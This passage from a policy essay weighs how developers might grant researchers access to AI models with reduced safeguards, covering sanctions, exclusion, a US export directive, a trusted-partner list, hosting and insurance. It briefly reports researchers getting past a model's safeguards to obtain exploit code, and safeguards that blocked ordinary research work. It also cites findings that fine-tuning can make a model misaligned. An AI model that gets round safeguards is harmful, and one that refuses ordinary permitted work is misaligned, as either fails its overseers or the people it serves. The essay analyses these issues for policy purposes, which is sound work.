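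Collective sanctions also give people a reason to hide breaches. Suppose the doctoral student from the earlier example confesses to leaving a transcript on a shared drive. The laboratory can report it or quietly delete the file. If the developer suspends the whole laboratory for 12 months after any breach, and has a 20% chance of discovering this one if nobody reports it, the laboratory loses 12 months of access by reporting the breach and an expected 2.4 months by hiding it. An honest supervisor might still report it, despite the greater loss of access.

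The developer could change this by treating breaches more leniently when they are reported promptly. If reporting led to a one-month suspension instead of a 12-month one, it would mean a shorter expected suspension than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above one in 12, about 8%. At a lower chance of discovery, the developer would have to be more lenient still. Britain's animal-research regulator expects establishments to report their own breaches and usually responds with no more than advice. A promise of leniency would also make the 24-hour reporting duty in OpenAI's biology terms easier to obey.

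If a developer is lenient, an organisation could be careless and then confess each time. The developer could limit this by reserving leniency for breaches that the organisation had tried to prevent and had not repeated. A person who deliberately caused a breach should not receive leniency.

UK Biobank's case gives mixed evidence on concealment. Its own controls did not detect the listings, so it depended on a report from a stranger, a researcher who asked to stay anonymous, possibly for fear of the consequences. But on 25 April, two days after UK Biobank had shut out everyone, a second anonymous researcher wrote with concerns about a different website. The shutdown evidently did not silence that person, though we don't know how many others kept quiet.

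UK Biobank banned all three hospitals even though their investigators helped when contacted. Those at Second Xiangya and Tongji confirmed that people at their hospitals were responsible, and the investigator at Chao-Yang gave a detailed response. None of them had come forward before UK Biobank contacted them, so they may not have deserved much leniency. Still, an investigator who discovers a leak in the future will know that being frank after UK Biobank made contact made no visible difference in these cases.

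### Stopping one study

A scheme that approves projects can impose a narrower penalty. It can stop the study in which the breach occurred without affecting the researchers' other work or the rest of their institution.

Suppose the 75 users belong to 15 studies of five people each, with the same 0.2% risk per person. The table compares what happens when the developer closes one account, one study or the whole organisation after each breach.

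| What the developer closes | One user's chance of losing access within a year | People who lose access per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible person's account | 0.2% | 0.15 |
| The study | 1.0% | 0.75 |
| The whole organisation | 14% | 10.5 |

Closing a study's access affects about five people, compared with one for an individual account and about 70 for the whole organisation. Those five probably know each other's work, so each has some chance of noticing a colleague's carelessness. The study may therefore be about the right size of group for Levinson's argument.

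Stopping a study works best when the study was the problem. Suppose the evaluation nonprofit starts testing factory control systems before the developer has approved that change to the study's plan. Nobody has leaked anything or acted in bad faith. The developer can pause the work, review the change and let the team's other studies continue. Banning the nonprofit would be excessive, and banning one researcher would be arbitrary if the whole team had agreed to the tests.

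Attaching trust to projects works badly when one person is at fault. A researcher who sold a transcript could propose a new study the following week, under a different title and perhaps with different colleagues. To stop this, the developer would need a record of the person's conduct as well as project approval. If the rest of the team were innocent, it would also be fairer to remove the culprit than to end the study.

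Stopping a study is also too narrow a response when an institution's controls have failed. UK Biobank approved projects separately, so it could have closed only the ones connected to the listings. Doing so at Second Xiangya and Tongji would have penalised the registered researchers on those projects and left other projects exposed to the same misuse of accounts. UK Biobank had not established that controls had failed at Chao-Yang or the China-Japan Union Hospital, so pausing the one project they shared would have been a more proportionate first step.

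The doctoral student's transcript could have ended up on the shared drive for any of these reasons, so the developer should find out which one applies before choosing a penalty. It can close the study's access that day as a precaution, set a date to review that decision, and ask the university to secure the file. If the student ignored clear instructions, the student should bear the penalty. If the supervisor told the whole team to use that drive, the supervisor is more to blame, and the student should not have a violation on their record for obeying. If the university promised secure storage but didn't provide it, the developer has a reason to suspend the university's other studies that hold similar material. Researchers who only send prompts through a monitored API could keep working, because the missing storage does not affect them.

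## Who is shut out, and how they might get in

The scheme rejects many researchers before anyone reads their work, whereas someone who loses access after a breach can at least ask for it back.

Schemes that attach trust to institutions exclude independent researchers. Half of the programmes Lavinda studied restrict the type of institution, individuals cannot normally apply for the deeper cyber tiers, and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires an affiliation. A bank has the money and lawyers to sign an access agreement for an employee who studies AI safety in the evenings, but it has no reason to do so. A three-person charity can sign one but may not own managed devices. Location can also matter. When OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to selected organisations, Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) asked who defines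 a "legitimate" user, and what this means for researchers outside Western institutions.

Vetting individuals admits many of these people but excludes others. A refugee may have no document that the identity check accepts. A gifted newcomer has no track record. A government can also bar people by nationality, however carefully they work.

Project approval mostly excludes certain kinds of work. Exploratory studies have no method to describe yet. An unfashionable study may have a clear method, but few reviewers may think its question matters. For example, three reviewers might each independently have a 90% chance of backing a conventional study but only a 50% chance of backing an unusual one.

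| Rule for approval | Conventional studies approved | Unusual studies approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers agree | 73% | 12.5% |
| Two of three agree | 97% | 50% |
| One reviewer is enough | 99.9% | 87.5% |

A panel of three reviewers could accept a study as worth doing if just one of them is enthusiastic about it, and still require all three to agree that it is safe.

### The foreign-national directive

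On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff.

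According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reached a similar one. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI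 and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. For a few days, those organisations could use the less guarded model while the public could not use the safer one. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often.

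Trust in the individual, the institution or the project would not have protected a foreign researcher from this order. A French postdoc with a clean record and an approved study at an approved American university would still have been barred as a foreign national. Verifying everyone's nationality beforehand could have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it would also have made such an order easier to impose.

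The ban has ended, but foreign researchers cannot be sure it will not return. The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the licence requirement even for "deemed exports", which are releases of technology to foreigners inside the US. The department kept the power to pull access back, however, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners, so even British testers with expertise and government backing were asked to wait.

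### The trusted-partner list

The second case concerns organisations. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to work with the government to select "trusted partners", who get the most capable models before the public does. The stated purpose is secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but the order does not specify how an organisation qualifies.

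On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, and did not name them. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The government's role then seemed to grow. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

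In August, officials showed leading AI companies a finished framework but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation remained uninformed, and that it was unclear which partners would qualify or whether any foreign government could. Fortune (2026) reported that the list of partners was a mystery to much of the industry. A month later, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, though nobody outside the administration was clear about how it worked.

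Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked for the documents that identify the trusted partners. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). So as of early November, a research group that wanted to become a trusted partner could not look up the criteria.

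Some secrecy may be sensible, because a public list of partners would show thieves where to find the strongest models, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities may be classified. But neither reason justifies hiding the qualifications an applicant needs. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, warns that the government could secretly admit one political party's national committee and refuse the other's. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened. Such favouritism would be much easier to detect if the criteria were published and applicants had to be given reasons for decisions.

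### What exclusion costs

Nobody seems to have measured how much published AI safety and security research comes from people without an institution. It would be hard to count, since someone may do the work alone and join an institution before the paper appears. A count would also miss studies that people never started.

Bug bounties suggest that individuals can contribute a lot to security. But many of the hackers on HackerOne presumably have an employer, so the platform's totals do not measure what independent researchers contributed.

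There is more evidence from small organisations, though most of it is anecdotal. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, doubted that safeguards were holding back outside safety researchers, because its author had not seen any complain. Several then did in the comments:

- One reported that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their team's work on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.
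- Someone at Forethought, a small research organisation, found that Fable 5 fairly often blocked ordinary strategy work, though after only about five days of use.
- A METR employee thought that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models can do AI research.
- Apollo did not have Fable 5 without its strict limits on AI research, according to another reply.

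Anthropic has changed some safeguards since, so these complaints may be partly out of date. Access also varied by developer. OpenAI, for example, had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards to evaluate before release. Other problems may have stayed private. Some commenters thought evaluators should keep quiet about special access, because disclosing it could attract hackers or lead other groups to pester the developer, but others strongly disagreed.

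Independent researchers may have had an easier time getting access in 2023. Commenters recalled that OpenAI shared the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, quite freely with outsiders, sometimes after just a Slack message. Developers were less willing to share helpful-only models. Such informal access helps people who know someone at the company. One commenter suspected that access to unreleased models might now need government approval too.

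The essay mainly argues that exclusion will do more harm as AI speeds up research. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and uses a forecast to estimate how much each kind would speed up software research.

| Forecast date | Best internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
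| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a three-month lag, the insiders' advantage grows from about 1.4 times in June 2028 to about 20 times in May 2029. The advantage grows like this only if progress keeps accelerating. If the speed-up instead doubled every three months, a three-month lag would always leave outsiders at half the insiders' pace. The forecast is very uncertain, and the author expects the table to overstate the gap, because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

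The argument is also about using models to speed up research. Someone studying a model's behaviour has a different problem, because an older model may not behave the same way.

### What outsiders can do without deeper access

Much research needs no special approval. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper led by the small nonprofit Truthful AI, reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and found a similar effect in an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Most experiments on models' internal workings also use open-weight models. According to Axios, the White House framework does not cover these models, so researchers left off the trusted-partner list can still use them.

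Public products are useful for security research too. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. So an independent researcher can find a serious flaw without first getting access with reduced safeguards.

But testing an open-weight model cannot show whether a closed model's safeguards work, or how the most capable models behave. The independent researcher in the earlier example wants to know how much one particular model could help an attacker. If that model refuses the researcher's requests, testing a weaker open model gives only a lower bound on that help.

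Reviewing individuals also costs money. If 1,000 independent researchers applied for a deeper cyber tier and each review took the three hours assumed earlier, a developer would need nearly two full-time staff for a year. If each review took 15 hours, it would need about nine. A leading AI company could afford either, but it might struggle to find enough reviewers who understand offensive security, and those reviewers would have less time for other safety work.

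The added risk may be modest if few outsiders are admitted. One commenter on the essay suggested admitting perhaps one outsider for every five employees with access. This would raise the total risk of misuse by 20% if outsiders were as risky as employees, and by 40% if they were twice as risky. More safety research could justify that increase if outsiders used a monitored API, but probably not if they received copies of the weights.

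### Borrowing an institution

The simplest remedy is for an existing institution to host the researcher. The host signs the agreement, provides a managed laptop and takes responsibility for a breach. Researchers get access to Danish statistical data through affiliation agreements, which suggests that hosting is practical, but these agreements don't show how well hosts supervise their guests.

A fiscal sponsor is a nonprofit that accepts grants for people or projects without their own legal organisation. In one common arrangement, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the researcher. In another, the researcher stays independent, and the sponsor passes on the money and checks how the researcher spends it. Only the first gives the sponsor much control over the work, so a developer that accepted the second would have a signature from an organisation that might never inspect the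 researcher's computer.

Hosts also have little reason to take the risk. Suppose a host earns a 10% fee on a $40,000 grant, and the study has a 1% chance of a breach that would cost the host $500,000. The $4,000 fee would be less than the expected loss of $5,000. A funder could pay a higher fee for supervision, or the developer could promise to suspend only the guest's study after a breach if the host had met its duties.

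Alternatively, the developer could host the researcher, who would work in its offices, on its devices, with a member of staff nearby. METR's three weeks at Anthropic showed that supervised work can succeed. But METR is an established evaluator, and there seems to be no public example of a developer offering the same arrangement to unaffiliated applicants.

Working on the developer's premises would suit a short study with very sensitive material. It would be difficult for someone who has a job, cares for a child or needs a visa, and it would not have helped foreigners under the June directive. The developer would also choose the visitors and watch them work, which is awkward if the visitors are investigating its failures. An outside body could choose them instead.

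### Letting someone else choose

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people for testing their models in good faith. Developers might protect only the researchers they liked, so the paper suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities or nonprofits, choose whom to protect, and giving rejected applicants a way to appeal.

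The original proposal mainly protects people who test products they can already use. For deeper access, the selecting body would also need to judge security and dangerous research. It may approve too many people if it faces no consequences when someone it approved causes harm, or too few if the public blames it for every breach but never notices when it rejects a good researcher. Publishing both its breach rate and the share of refusals overturned on appeal would make both kinds of mistake visible.

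No major AI developer appears to have handed over the choice of who gets reduced safeguards in this way. The closest trials are discouraging, because Article 40's regulators have been slow and the US government's role in choosing trusted partners has been opaque. A selector independent of the developer is useful, but applicants also need published criteria, deadlines and reasons for decisions.

As well as choosing who gets access, a public broker takes applications in one place and matches successful applicants with resources from many providers. The US National Science Foundation launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects with computing, data and models from government agencies and companies, which shows that a broker can persuade competing companies to contribute to a shared scheme.

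The NAIRR pilot is weaker evidence for deeper access, because it mainly offers computing power and ordinary tools. It also serves researchers at US institutions, so an independent researcher would still need a host. A broker of access to models with reduced safeguards would have to accept individuals and pay for their security checks. It would also need binding promises from developers. Otherwise, a company could withdraw its model whenever it disliked a study.

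### Insurance and bonds

An independent researcher could also replace an institution's financial backing with a bond, which is a deposit they lose if they break the rules, or with liability insurance, which pays for some of the harm.

The researcher described earlier, with $200,000 in assets, faced an expected penalty of $40,000 for selling confidential records. If they put $100,000 of their own savings into a bond, they could still lose only $200,000, so the expected penalty would not change. The bond would make the money easier to collect, but it would deter them no more than a lawsuit that was certain to succeed. If a funder deposited another $100,000, the researcher would lose nothing extra unless they had to repay the funder. But the funder would have a reason to choose and supervise the researcher carefully.

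Insurance could do more to prevent carelessness. In the earlier example, secure storage cost $5,000 and cut the chance of a $10 million leak from 2% to 1%. If a leak had a 20% chance of being traced, an insurer covering the full harm would expect to pay $40,000 without the storage and $20,000 with it. The insurer could offer a $20,000 discount to anyone who installed the storage, leaving the researcher $15,000 better off after paying for it.

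This works only if the insurer can check that the researcher uses the storage. Even the discounted premium would exceed $20,000, which few independent researchers could pay. Insurers also have little data for pricing breaches of AI access, and most policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the person they cover. There is no well-known case of a developer accepting a bond or an insurance policy in place of an institution. Either might help a funded researcher who handles confidential records, but neither could cover the harm from a pandemic.

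### The independent researcher's best route

An independent researcher can start without a sponsor by building and testing the experiment on an open-weight model, and can use Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue to find out which parts a closed model will already do. They can then list the exact requests the closed model refused and explain why the study needs them. This takes some work, but it would persuade a host more than a general request for access.

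The evaluation nonprofit is probably the best host. If it has Anthropic's Red Team Access, it could hire the researcher into its approved team on a four-month contract, run the background check and lend them a managed laptop. A colleague could review the researcher's test plan and any material the researcher wants to take away. The researcher would need to be a working member of the team, because adding an outsider in name only would misuse the approval.

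Before starting, the nonprofit and the researcher should agree in writing that the nonprofit can stop the study if it finds a security problem, but not because it dislikes the results. The agreement should also give the researcher personal credit for any vulnerabilities they find and, at the end, a signed statement of how they used the access. The next host or developer can then see a record of the researcher's conduct, even though the access ends with the contract.

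This route depends on a willing nonprofit with its own approval. A researcher who can't find one could ask the developer to run their test code or let them do the study in its offices, but neither company advertises either option for individuals in its cyber programme. Until one does, the researcher can publish what they learn from open-weight models and report flaws in public products, but they cannot run the study they proposed.
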